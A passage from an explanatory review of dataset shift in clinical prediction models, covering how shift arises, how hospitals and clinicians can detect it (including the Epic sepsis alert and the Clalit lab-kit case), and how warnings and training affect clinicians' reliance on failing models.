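| Risk of cancer without weight loss | 8/939 = 0.9% | 14/945 = 1.5% |
| Risk of cancer from smoking history alone | 2% | 2% |

A model that learned from the first column would now overestimate the risk of people who have lost weight and underestimate the risk of everyone else. A model that used only smoking history would remain correct, but it would give all 1,000 people the same 2% risk, so it would rank them no better than chance. A designer has to choose between a more informative input and a more stable one. In a 2020 Biostatistics article, Subbaswamy and Saria argued for models that rely on stable relationships, the "shift-stable" approach that the letter recommends.

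A diagram also lets people who know the clinic check its assumptions. A radiologist might object that wider screening affects how many people are diagnosed with lung cancer, as well as how much weight they have lost. If so, the diagram needs a second arrow from the square, and the model based on smoking is no longer safe either. Castro and colleagues see this openness to dispute as the main benefit, but admit that the hard part is identifying the right assumptions.

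Castro and colleagues begin their primer on medical images by asking whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. To find out, the reader can imagine editing the image and consider whether the label would change. Retouching a photograph of a mole would not change the biopsy result, so the disease causes the image. Retouching could change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", so in that case the image causes the label. When the disease causes the image, the shifts to expect are changes in how common the disease is or how it looks. When the image causes the label, they are changes in the kinds of patient or in how experts label the images.

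After reading either primer, a clinician could work with a data scientist to correct a diagram of how the data arise. Castro and colleagues give six steps for this, starting with finding out how staff collected and labelled the data and ending with the full diagram. But the diagram doesn't show the size of an effect, so the numbers in the table had to come from elsewhere. A change of policy, for example, might alter weight loss too little to matter. Both primers also use probability notation that would put off many ward staff.

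### Simulated patients

Dockès and colleagues wrote their tutorial for researchers who look for biomarkers, measurements that indicate a disease or a bodily state. They invent a population in which older people are more likely to be ill and age also affects two measurements. They train models on a mostly young sample and test them on an older one. Because the data are invented, readers can see the true boundary between healthy and ill people and how far each model is from it. A flexible model did well on the older people without any correction, but a straight-line model did badly.

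The tutorial is most useful where it corrects habits that serve researchers well in other work. Someone trained in epidemiology would probably try to remove the influence of age by subtracting the part of each measurement that age predicts. In the simulation, this made both kinds of model perform poorly because age carried information about the disease. It also lowered performance in every comparison on the UK Biobank smoking data. Dockès and colleagues also warn against recruiting very similar participants and against expecting simpler models to cope better with shift.

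For covariate shift they suggest importance weighting, the remedy that fails in the invented sepsis case. Each training patient gets a weight equal to

share of such patients in the target population / share of such patients in the training data

If the training data include 80 men and 20 women, but the clinic sees equal numbers of men and women, weighting counts each man as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a patient and each woman as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted data then contain 50 of each. Weighting can't help if the training data include no women. Even when it works, the results for half the clinic depend on 20 people. On the Biobank data, weighting improved a simple linear model but made a more flexible one worse.

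Another simulation shows why it matters how patients are selected for a dataset. A model estimates tumour size from the brightness of a scan, which equals tumour size plus the dose of contrast dye, plus noise. If researchers discard scans based on their brightness, the model still learns the correct relationship between brightness and tumour size. If patients who received little dye seldom enter the dataset, the model learns that a given brightness usually comes with a lot of dye and therefore a small tumour, so it underestimates tumour size in patients who received little dye.

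A researcher could use all this before building a model, but it would help a hospital committee much less. The tutorial closes with six recommendations, such as collecting diverse data and checking performance across demographic groups, but none is about monitoring a model once it is in use.

### The vocabulary of epidemiology

*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) explains dataset shift in terms of epidemiology, which many clinicians have learned some of. Differences between two hospitals in the kinds of patient they enrol are described as selection, and differences in their scanners or examiners as measurement error. Whether a model works elsewhere is a question of transportability, which clinical researchers divide into types by what has changed, such as the period, the place, the methods of data collection, the severity of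 disease or the length of follow-up.

Medicine already has names for some surprising cases of shift, such as the "Will Rogers" phenomenon in cancer care, which Butler and colleagues mention. Suppose 100 patients have early-stage cancer, of whom 80 survive five years, and 100 have late-stage cancer, of whom 30 survive. A sharper scanner finds hidden spread in 20 of the early-stage patients, 10 of whom will survive, and doctors reclassify all 20 as late-stage. Survival rises from 80% to 88% in the early stage and from 30% to 33% in the late stage, though nobody lives longer. A model trained on the old stages would now underestimate survival in both.

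Wan and colleagues turn their scheme into ten statements that a reader can agree or disagree with when comparing two datasets. One is that both datasets used the same criteria for including patients, and another is that the same processes introduced error into the measurements. The list comes closest to a tool that a committee could use before a purchase, provided the vendor reveals enough about its data. It is awkward to score because agreement is reassuring for some statements and a warning for others. Wan and colleagues also leave it to future research to test whether different raters would give the same answers.

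They also trained models on 10,000 patients in a simulation, tested each on 1,000 further samples from the same population, and found that the error varied from sample to sample without any shift, a point the other explanations mostly leave out. A hospital that sees a lower score than the vendor advertised should therefore ask for a confidence interval, the range of values compatible with chance, before it attributes the difference to shift.

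### The same words with different meanings

A reader who moves from one text to another will find familiar words used in new ways, and "drift" is probably the worst. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* uses it for changes over time, as this subject's terminology usually does. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* treats "dataset or model drift" as the same thing as dataset shift. In *What the AI era doctor should know*, a review of proposed AI competencies for doctors, "dataset drift" refers to differences across sites, devices and populations. Other terms vary as much:

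| Term | One use | Another use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs changes and their link with the outcome does not (Dockès and colleagues) | The mix of inputs changes, whether or not the link does (Wan and colleagues) |
| Domain shift | Any mismatch between datasets (Butler and colleagues) | A change in how staff or devices measure things (Wan and colleagues) |
| Case mix | How common and severe the disease is, how long patients have had it and what else they suffer from (Butler and colleagues) | In everyday hospital use, the kinds of patient a service sees |
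| Transportable | A model from one setting is equally valid in another (Castro and colleagues) | Researchers can work out the relationship for the new setting, perhaps with some new data (Wan and colleagues) |

The disagreement about covariate shift matters in practice because a model can be left alone only if the link between inputs and outcome stays the same. Wan and colleagues also count cases where the link changes as covariate shift, and give an example from their own research on sleep apnoea. They matched sleep clinic patients with members of the public on every measured characteristic, but prediction still did not work equally well in both groups, because doctors refer patients partly for reasons that nobody records. But their diagram of covariate shift has an arrow from the shift to the inputs alone, which implies that the link does not change, so the paper is inconsistent.

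The term "case mix" is a problem because it can cover several of the types of shift that statisticians distinguish. An increase in severe cases can change the inputs, the frequency of the outcome, and the relationship between inputs and outcome at once. A nurse's report that "the case mix has changed" is useful, but a committee can't choose a remedy from it.

### What curricula teach about shift

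Most clinicians who learn about dataset shift will do so in a course on AI. The most explicit guidance comes from radiology, where four North American societies published a joint syllabus, *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline and colleagues, 2025). It sets out separate competencies for people who use AI systems, buy them, advise on their development or build them.

The letter's main advice is that users should know a model can respond unexpectedly to inputs very unlike its training data, for instance after a change of patients, scanners or imaging protocols. They should also know that performance can suddenly get worse, and have someone to alert if it does. The main text never uses the term "dataset shift". It warns users about sudden changes but not slow ones, though the risk scores for heart surgery and kidney injury got worse over years.

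Kitamura and colleagues assign monitoring mainly to purchasers. They want purchasers to set up procedures that can detect a loss of accuracy and to budget for them. They list "post-deployment monitoring/evaluation" among the purchaser's competencies and suggest that a governance committee can help. They do not prescribe a teaching method, because they intend the document as a syllabus and leave the curriculum to others.

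Competency lists for medical students are broader. *What and when* used repeated rounds of questions to reach agreement among experts on seven competencies and 37 learning objectives. The seventh competency is for final-year students to keep up with new AI technologies and judge their effect on patients. This covers new tools, but shift affects tools already in use. *A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students* lists 21 competencies, including identifying bias from the quality and sources of data. A student could learn to do this and still not expect a model trained on good data to go wrong later.

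*AI Competency* sorts most of the current proposals into five domains: how AI works, ethics and law, data, evaluating tools, and using them. Monitoring would fit under evaluation, which it describes as making sure that tools meet the necessary standards, but the teacher decides whether students learn to do this once or repeatedly. The framework in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* is more specific. It asks clinicians to understand calibration, recognise when a model is extrapolating beyond its training data, and check alerts for differences between demographic groups. These skills are directly relevant to shift, but the same paper notes that most research on health professionals and AI measures their willingness to use it, not their ability to judge it.

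Several reviews suggest that teaching lags behind the lists. *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology* found that residency courses, workshops, journal clubs and exercises in evaluating algorithms varied widely, and that objective tests of competence and long-term follow-up were uncommon. *Radiology AI training and assessment* reports that in Britain, trainees' access to AI tools depends on their region and few radiologists have experience with AI. It recommends that the Royal College of Radiologists set standards for teaching before anyone adds AI to assessments.

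Engineers get a longer explanation, and MIT's course on machine learning for healthcare devotes a whole lecture to shift, Kellis's *Dataset Shift*. On one slide, Kellis describes a model moving from a hospital in Boston to one in San Francisco and asks students what kinds of shift to expect and why. Possible answers include differences in the machines, in the patients' age and health, and in how doctors choose treatments. The question requires no mathematics, and a ward nurse could probably answer it as well as an engineering student.

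## Can clinicians notice shift in a system they use?

In their 2021 letter, Finlayson and colleagues assume that clinicians will notice when a model's predictions stop fitting their own judgment. The only case they cite in support is the sepsis alert that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off in April 2020. Two other studies of the same alert include numbers that the letter lacks, and they suggest that the nurses noticed a real problem, but not the model's main fault.

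### The sepsis alert in the pandemic

The Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission because nurses reported too many of them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020. They treated a score of 6 or more as an alert, counted at most one per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

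| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts as a share of patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right that alerts had become more common. Part of the rise in the last column came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which removed patients who rarely set off alerts. If only patients without alerts had left, the original 953 alerts would have equalled 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The rest of the rise to 21% came from 410 extra alerts a day, a 43% increase, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

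Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't check whether the extra alerts were correct. Many of them may have been correct, because the patients who remained were sicker on average. The researchers point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections. Pausing the alert was therefore reasonable whether or not the model had become less accurate.

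The letter goes further by describing the alerts as spurious and the episode as dataset shift, which the letter defines in a way that means the model performed worse. Karandeep Singh of Michigan co-wrote both papers, and the later one says only that dataset shift could have caused the increase.

The nurses noticed a change in their workload, which they could do without knowing whether any particular alert was correct. A shift that reduces the number of alerts would be unlikely to prompt the same complaint, as in the invented sepsis example, where alerts became rarer as they became less reliable.

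### The same model before the pandemic

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, before COVID-19. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It flagged 6,971 patients but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%).

The model therefore flagged 843 patients with sepsis, who made up 12% of all the patients it flagged. It flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without, so an alert roughly doubled the odds of sepsis, whereas the alert in the invented example multiplied them by eight. Doctors had given all but 183 of the 843 patients antibiotics promptly, so the model flagged 38 patients for every one with sepsis who had not received them promptly.

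The letter presents the alert as a model that the pandemic broke and doesn't mention that it already performed poorly. The alert's worst fault is that it misses two-thirds of sepsis cases. Nurses can't find this fault by judging the alerts they receive, because a missed case produces no alert. Researchers found it by comparing the scores with the records of every patient.

Michigan's result was much worse than the performance Epic had reported from its own data on 405,000 patient encounters. Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. Epic replied in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*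 that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts, but the model would miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed.

The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Good reports from one hospital's staff are therefore weak evidence that the model will work well at another.

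Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes as trained on local data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a large improvement, but the model still had a low positive predictive value and produced many alerts. Nurses who expect most alerts to be false will find it hard to notice a small increase in the proportion that are false.

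### Why one clinician sees little

Clinicians have difficulty noticing shift mostly because they see too few alerts. In the invented example, the positive predictive value falls from 47% to 30%. Before the shift, the expected number of correct alerts among n is 0.47n, with a standard deviation of √(n × 0.47 × 0.53). For 20 alerts, the standard deviation is 2.2, so the drop from 9.4 expected correct alerts to 5.9 is only 1.6 standard deviations.

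The gap in standard deviations is about 0.35 × √n, so it grows as people pool their alerts:

| Alerts checked | Correct before the shift | Correct after | Gap in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 9 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 75 | 35 | 22 | 3.0 |
| 135 (from 1,000 patients) | 64 | 40 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 471 | 296 | 11.0 |

Fifty nurses who have each seen 20 alerts have enough evidence between them to make the change unmistakable, but none of them has enough alone, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a model still works. A committee that receives a single complaint can check the last few hundred alerts.

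A smaller shift takes far more data to detect. If the positive predictive value fell from 47% to 42%, someone would have to check about 900 alerts for the gap to reach three standard deviations. Detection is also harder when correct alerts are rare. With a positive predictive value of 12%, as in the Michigan validation, a nurse who checked 20 alerts would find them all false about 8% of the time. If the value halved, this would happen 29% of the time, so a run of 20 false alerts is only weak evidence that the value has fallen.

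Individual clinicians can notice a collapse in a system's performance. If the share of correct alerts fell from 47% to 5%, the number of correct alerts in 20 would typically be nearly four standard deviations below the number expected at the old rate. Mayo's stroke detector failed on this scale, finding only one stroke in ten.

These calculations overestimate clinicians' ability to notice shift, because they assume that the nurse learns whether each alert was right and remembers the count. In practice, the nurse often goes off duty or the patient moves to another ward before anyone settles the diagnosis.

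### What bedside staff noticed, and what they missed

Logs of individual predictions make it possible to compare what staff noticed with what happened. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a system that records a model's inputs and outputs each time it runs, along with outcomes and users' feedback where available. One trial covered 212 patients in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, where a model called BEACON warns of failing circulation or breathing.

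The unit's clinicians complained of frequent alarms just after admission. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms did come in a patient's first hour. Alarms in that hour were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated, so the hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors. The letter's process is meant to work this way, with staff reporting a pattern, someone checking it against the data, and the hospital changing the system.

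The log also showed a more dangerous fault that clinicians had not reported. BEACON relies on lactate, which builds up in the blood when circulation is poor. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if the last lactate result was less than two hours old and 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that doctors test patients they are worried about. A doctor could take a falling score as good news when it had fallen only because nobody had repeated the test.

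BEACON's developers had looked for this effect before the launch and found it to be minor. But their training and test data both left out moments when a blood pressure or lactate measurement was missing, which was when the problem was worst. The mismatch between development data and use therefore existed from the first day.

Disagreement between clinician and model can also mean that the clinician is wrong. In a second trial, in Ho Chi Minh City, a model used data from wearable sensors to predict when tetanus patients would get worse. Noori and colleagues examined one patient's alerts. Clinicians confirmed eight as correct at the time, but dismissed or doubted five others that came within six hours of the patient's deterioration. Another 20 were false. One patient is very little evidence, but the case gives a committee reason to check a reported disagreement before blaming the model.

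### A new laboratory kit at Clalit

Some changes are almost impossible to notice on a ward. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to predict which patients with chronic illnesses will need hospital care within a year, so that nurses can contact them first. The model has 48 inputs, and Clalit trained it in 2020 on 2018 data. In March 2023 Clalit's laboratories switched to a new test kit for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that rises when tissue is damaged. The model uses each patient's latest result, so its inputs changed gradually as more patients were tested with the new kit.

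Clalit monitored the model's inputs automatically, and in mid-2023 the system detected a shift in the enzyme values, which investigators traced to the kit. A nurse could hardly have noticed the shift, since each result still looked plausible and the predicted risks barely changed. Monitoring outcomes would have been slow, because a prediction made in March 2023 covers the year to March 2024.

The harm was probably small. Noori and colleagues reran the model on past data with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, nearly 10% of patients had risk scores that were off by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% had scores off by more than one point. The researchers note that the effect could have been larger if the changed input had mattered more to the model, but they don't report that any patient received worse care. The case is good evidence that monitoring can find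 a hidden technical change and its cause, but weak evidence that it prevents harm.

A simpler method would have been to require the laboratory staff who switched kits to tell whoever runs the model. They knew about the change in March, so this rule would have saved several months. The letter's checklist asks for this kind of warning.

### Updating a model when its inputs shift

Detecting shift is useful only if someone can act on it. Subasri and colleagues tested both detecting shift and updating the model in response, using their model that predicts death within two weeks at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained it on admissions from 2010 to 2018. It used 91 inputs, such as laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports, to make a new prediction for each patient every 24 hours.

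Their detector does not need data on which patients died. It compares the model's predictions for recent and earlier patients, and a statistical test estimates how likely a difference that large would be if both groups came from the same population. The researchers chose this method after comparing several on deliberately altered data. They then simulated daily use from March 2019 to August 2020, looking at the latest 14 days each time.

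The detector found no shift between earlier years and the pandemic period as a whole, but it did find one in April 2020, during the first wave. A brief shift can therefore go undetected in a long comparison window. In the same study, models trained at teaching hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but not the other way round. For patients aged 65 or over, a model trained at community hospitals had an AUROC 0.05 lower at teaching hospitals. Adding more community hospital patients to the training data steadily worsened the results at teaching hospitals.

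The updates worked best with 1,000 hospital stays for the shift test and the previous 60 days of data for retraining. Updating when the detector found a shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. It also worked better than not updating the model during the pandemic, with a reported AUROC gain of 0.44.

That last figure is hard to accept. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to fall to 0.56 or below, close to guessing, in a period when the same study found no overall shift. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size isn't reliable enough to plan around. The paper is also inconsistent about when the numbers of BNP and D-dimer tests changed, giving 2015 for BNP in one place and 2017 to 2019 in another.

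The study used only past records, so no doctor saw the predictions and no patient's care changed. Retraining the model also required data on which patients had died, which detecting the shift did not. The researchers warn that updating a model can make it lose what it learned earlier, and that each hospital would have to find its own settings.

### When the inputs change and the model still works

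A monitor that compares inputs can't determine whether a change is harmful. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) show this with a model that detects tumour by comparing tissue images with written descriptions. They took images from five hospitals. Three used the same scanner and served as the reference, and the other two each used a different scanner.

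They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of the two new hospitals and measured how far each batch differed from the reference, relative to the normal variation within the reference. On two common measures, both hospitals' images differed by about 25 times the normal variation. On a third, the second hospital's images differed about twice as much as the first's (270 times the normal variation against 130). Yet the model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the second.

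An alarm on the inputs would therefore have been correct at both hospitals but useful at only one. The Canadian chest X-ray classifier during COVID-19 is another example. Fernández-Narro and colleagues found that shifts in hospital records matched changes in models' accuracy, but this is only weak evidence to the contrary. The match rests on a single change, the switch of diagnosis codes, and almost anything else that changed once around 2015 would have matched too.

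Guan and Zhou suggest watching the model's confidence as well. One version of their index is twice the average distance between the predicted probability and 0.5. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 give an index of 0.8, and predictions of 0.53 and 0.47 give 0.06. The index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where the model failed and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. This is promising, but all 20 batches from each hospital came from one scanner, so the evidence covers only two scanners.

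Clinicians also can't use a model's confidence to detect errors that it makes with high confidence. For example, the COVID-19 model trained before mass vaccination would keep giving similar patients the same outdated risk estimates with the same confidence.

False alarms are another problem. If a hospital tested each of 48 inputs at the usual 5% significance level, it would expect two or three alarms per round even with nothing wrong. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes a dashboard that helps staff choose which alarms to look at first. The dashboard compares the last two weeks of data with the training data and lists each input's importance to the model beside the size of its shift. Clalit's enzyme would probably have ranked low on such a list.

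Dolin and colleagues propose two separate statistical tests. The first checks whether the data have changed. The second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance, τ, that the hospital sets in advance based on what would matter to patients. The second test addresses the question clinicians care about, but it requires data on patient outcomes.

### Outcomes come late, and treatment changes them

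For many models, the true answer is expensive or slow to obtain. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* cites as examples outcomes that someone must label by hand and predictions of death within six months. A hospital that checks a six-month prediction learns how the model was performing at least half a year ago. Gradual declines are especially easy to miss in the meantime, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) points out.

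Treatment can also make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without help. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent half of these cases, so 20 patients deteriorate. The records show a positive predictive value of 20%, although 40% of the alerts were correct. The model appears less accurate the more cases staff prevent, and a committee that relied on the records alone might switch off an alert that was helping patients.

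The model can also change its own inputs. In Bern, the chance of a lactate test within four hours was 74% after a circulation alarm and 60% at comparable times without one. Noori and colleagues caution that doctors may have ordered the tests because they had independently noticed the patient getting worse. If the alarms did cause some of the tests, the model was getting fresher data partly because of its own output, and switching it off would change the records it learned from.

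### Which observer can catch which failure

These limits differ enough that one observer can often catch what another misses:

| Observer | Well placed to catch | Likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors and nurses | A surge in alerts, a near-total failure, a pattern that recurs on their own ward | Modest declines, missed cases, falsely reassuring scores |
| Laboratory, IT and department staff | Planned changes, before they reach the model | Changes among patients, and effects on models they don't know about |
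| Monitors of inputs | New test kits, recoded variables, missing data | Concept shift that leaves the inputs alone, and whether a change does harm |
| Monitors of outputs | Changes in the number of alerts or in the model's confidence | A model that is confidently wrong |
| Reviews of outcomes | Missed cases, poor calibration, concept shift | Recent problems, failures in small groups, errors that treatment hides |

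Small groups are the hardest to assign. In a third MedLog trial, Noori and colleagues followed an Epic model that predicts missed appointments at Mount Sinai in New York. It predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening clinics had a different mix of services, with women's health making up 42.2% of appointments against 5.9% at other times. Evening appointments accounted for only 2,122 of the 2.9 million predictions, so an error of this size would hardly affect the overall average. The evening receptionists could see that more than half the patients were missing, but they would also need to see the predictions to recognise that the model had failed.

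## Do warnings and training help people stop relying on a failing model?

The quickest response to a model that a committee suspects is failing is to warn the staff who use it, and the usual longer-term proposal is to train them. In experiments, warnings make people follow a model's advice less often, but it is less clear that people then reject the wrong advice and keep the good advice. The model stayed the same throughout almost all the experiments, so the evidence on drift is indirect.

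Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. It can lead to over-reliance, which means following a model's wrong advice when one's own judgment would have been better. People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which researchers call under-reliance or AI aversion.

### Do people trust a model less on unfamiliar cases?

Research on how people rely on models under shift is fairly recent. Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!*, on covariate shift, and Liu, Lai and Tan's *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* both appeared in 2021. Earlier researchers had usually split one dataset at random, so their participants saw the model only on cases similar to its training data.

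Liu and colleagues also included out-of-distribution cases, which differ from the data the model learned from. Some participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and an out-of-distribution case might be a young defendant when the model had learned only from older ones. Others identified people's professions from short biographies. When a case was out-of-distribution, participants judging defendants agreed with the model less often and accepted a smaller share of its wrong predictions, but those reading biographies agreed with it more often. People's sense of when to doubt a model therefore seems to depend on the task.

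In every task, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone on familiar cases. On unfamiliar defendants they occasionally did slightly better than the model, though partly because the model is weaker there.

The same researchers let some participants change a case's details and see how the prediction changed. Participants whose task was to predict reoffending found the model's help more useful with this feature, but their decisions did not improve. They were more likely to fixate on age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. Hospitals therefore can't assume that staff who like a model's explanations will oversee it better.

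Unfamiliar cases are harder to handle when they are mixed with ordinary ones. *Warnings and Endorsements* describes an online experiment in which people adjusted a model's predictions. They should have made larger adjustments on outliers, the cases unlike the training data. Participants who saw a mixture adjusted both kinds by similar amounts, and their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind. A hospital that takes over a rural practice faces this harder situation, because the new patients arrive among the old ones.

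In three randomised experiments, Lu and Yin (*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*) found that when people seldom learn whether a model was right, they judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. This is risky under dataset shift, because a model that still gets the easy cases right could keep a doctor's trust after it has started to fail on the hard ones, where the doctor most needs help.

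### Clinicians given wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated images with suggestions from a simulated AI. Even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Part of this gap may come from correct suggestions improving their ratings, but wrong suggestions clearly misled radiologists who were doing their own job.

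Experience may still give some protection. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents in which the more senior residents' odds of automation bias were less than a tenth of the juniors' (odds ratio 0.09). The residents judged written descriptions of breast cases, without images, and the researchers want larger studies to check the result.

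A model that keeps making the same kind of error is closer to what shift produces. In a 2023 JAMA study, clinicians diagnosed written cases, some with help from a deliberately biased model. The biased model lowered their accuracy, and explanations of its output did not fully make up for this.

The participants in these studies didn't see what happened to the patients, but the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) did. In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 invented patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered.

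The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Their own choices then helped to make the labels look right, as these expected numbers show:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 30 | 30 |
| Treated | 26.8 | 16.7 |
| Treated patients who recover (70%) | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Untreated patients who recover (20%) | 0.6 | 2.7 |
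| All recoveries | 19.4 | 14.4 |

The group that the AI favoured had more recoveries overall, but treated patients recovered at the same rate in both groups. To find the fault, physicians had to compare only the treated patients across the two groups. Asked afterwards to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave average ratings of 70 for the favoured group and 51 for the other. The correct answer was 50 for both.

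In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the treatment had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was 0 for both.

Vinas and colleagues point out that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no other information about the patients. They also weren't told whether the AI had been tested. On a real ward they would know much more. Still, most physicians did not use the recoveries shown on the screen to correct their view of the treatment.

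### Trusting less and trusting better

An intervention that makes people follow a model less can still leave them with worse decisions. Take an invented model that answers a yes-or-no question, so that rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. At first a doctor follows 90% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. The table compares two effects that a warning might have, for a model that is right in 80 of 100 cases and for one that is right in 50:

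| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions, model right in 80 | Correct decisions, model right in 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 90% | 70% | 78 | 60 |
| Trusts it less | 70% | 50% | 66 | 60 |
| Trusts it better | 90% | 50% | 82 | 70 |

The middle row follows a general rule. If the model is right in a share p of cases, and the doctor becomes less likely to follow its advice by the same amount d whether the advice is right or wrong, the share of correct decisions changes by d × (1 − 2p). This is positive only when p is below one half. If shift had lowered a model's accuracy from 80% to 70%, a warning that made doctors 20 percentage points less likely to follow any of its advice would reduce correct decisions by another 8 in every 100.

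The rule treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is rarely true in medicine. A sepsis alert that is right 30% of the time is usually wrong, but doctors should probably still check the patients it flags, because missing sepsis is much worse than an unnecessary check.

Radiologists who had learned to distrust and ignore a helpful AI system would also lose some of its benefits. In a randomised Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%.

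Researchers therefore need to count over-reliance and under-reliance separately. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) does this for two AI systems, one that uses tools in a way physicians can check and one that only reasons. Over-reliance was 23.9% with the tool-using system and 27.4% with the other, while under-reliance was 4.6% and 52.9%. Physicians made 50 fewer errors of trust with the tool-using system, and 32 of those 50 came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The significant overall result could easily hide that they were nearly as likely to accept a wrong answer from the tool-using system as from the other.

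Clinicians can also lose too much trust in a model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes some in which trust collapsed after clinicians saw the AI make errors, even though its performance stayed within the expected range. It also describes ten that reported over-reliance or related biases.

### Telling people that the model can be wrong

The simplest intervention is a sentence or two of warning. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants sorted 60 invented tissue samples into ill and healthy, based on whether they had more dark or light cells, with suggestions from a simulated AI. They then sorted 25 more without help. The AI's errors were either all false positives or all false negatives.

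In the first experiment, with 175 university students, one group learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. A third group was told nothing about its accuracy. Although the first two messages are equivalent, people who were told the error rate followed the wrong suggestions less and were less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. Earlier studies by Kim and Song found no difference between the two wordings, so the effect may depend on the task.

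The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased. In the second, with 198 people, the warning reduced how much of the AI's bias people acquired. The third, with 243 people, included a group that worked without AI. The warning gave some protection, but people who used the AI with the warning still made more errors than that group.

The task in these experiments was very easy, and participants in an earlier study had done it well without help. A warning that led people to ignore the AI would therefore have appeared to work at least as well as one that taught them to judge its advice. The results show that people can trust a model less after a warning, but they are weak evidence that people get better at judging when to trust it. The finding about wording is still easy to apply. After the shift in the invented sepsis example, a committee could tell nurses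 that 70% of the alerts are false, which seems more likely to make them check than telling them that 30% are right.

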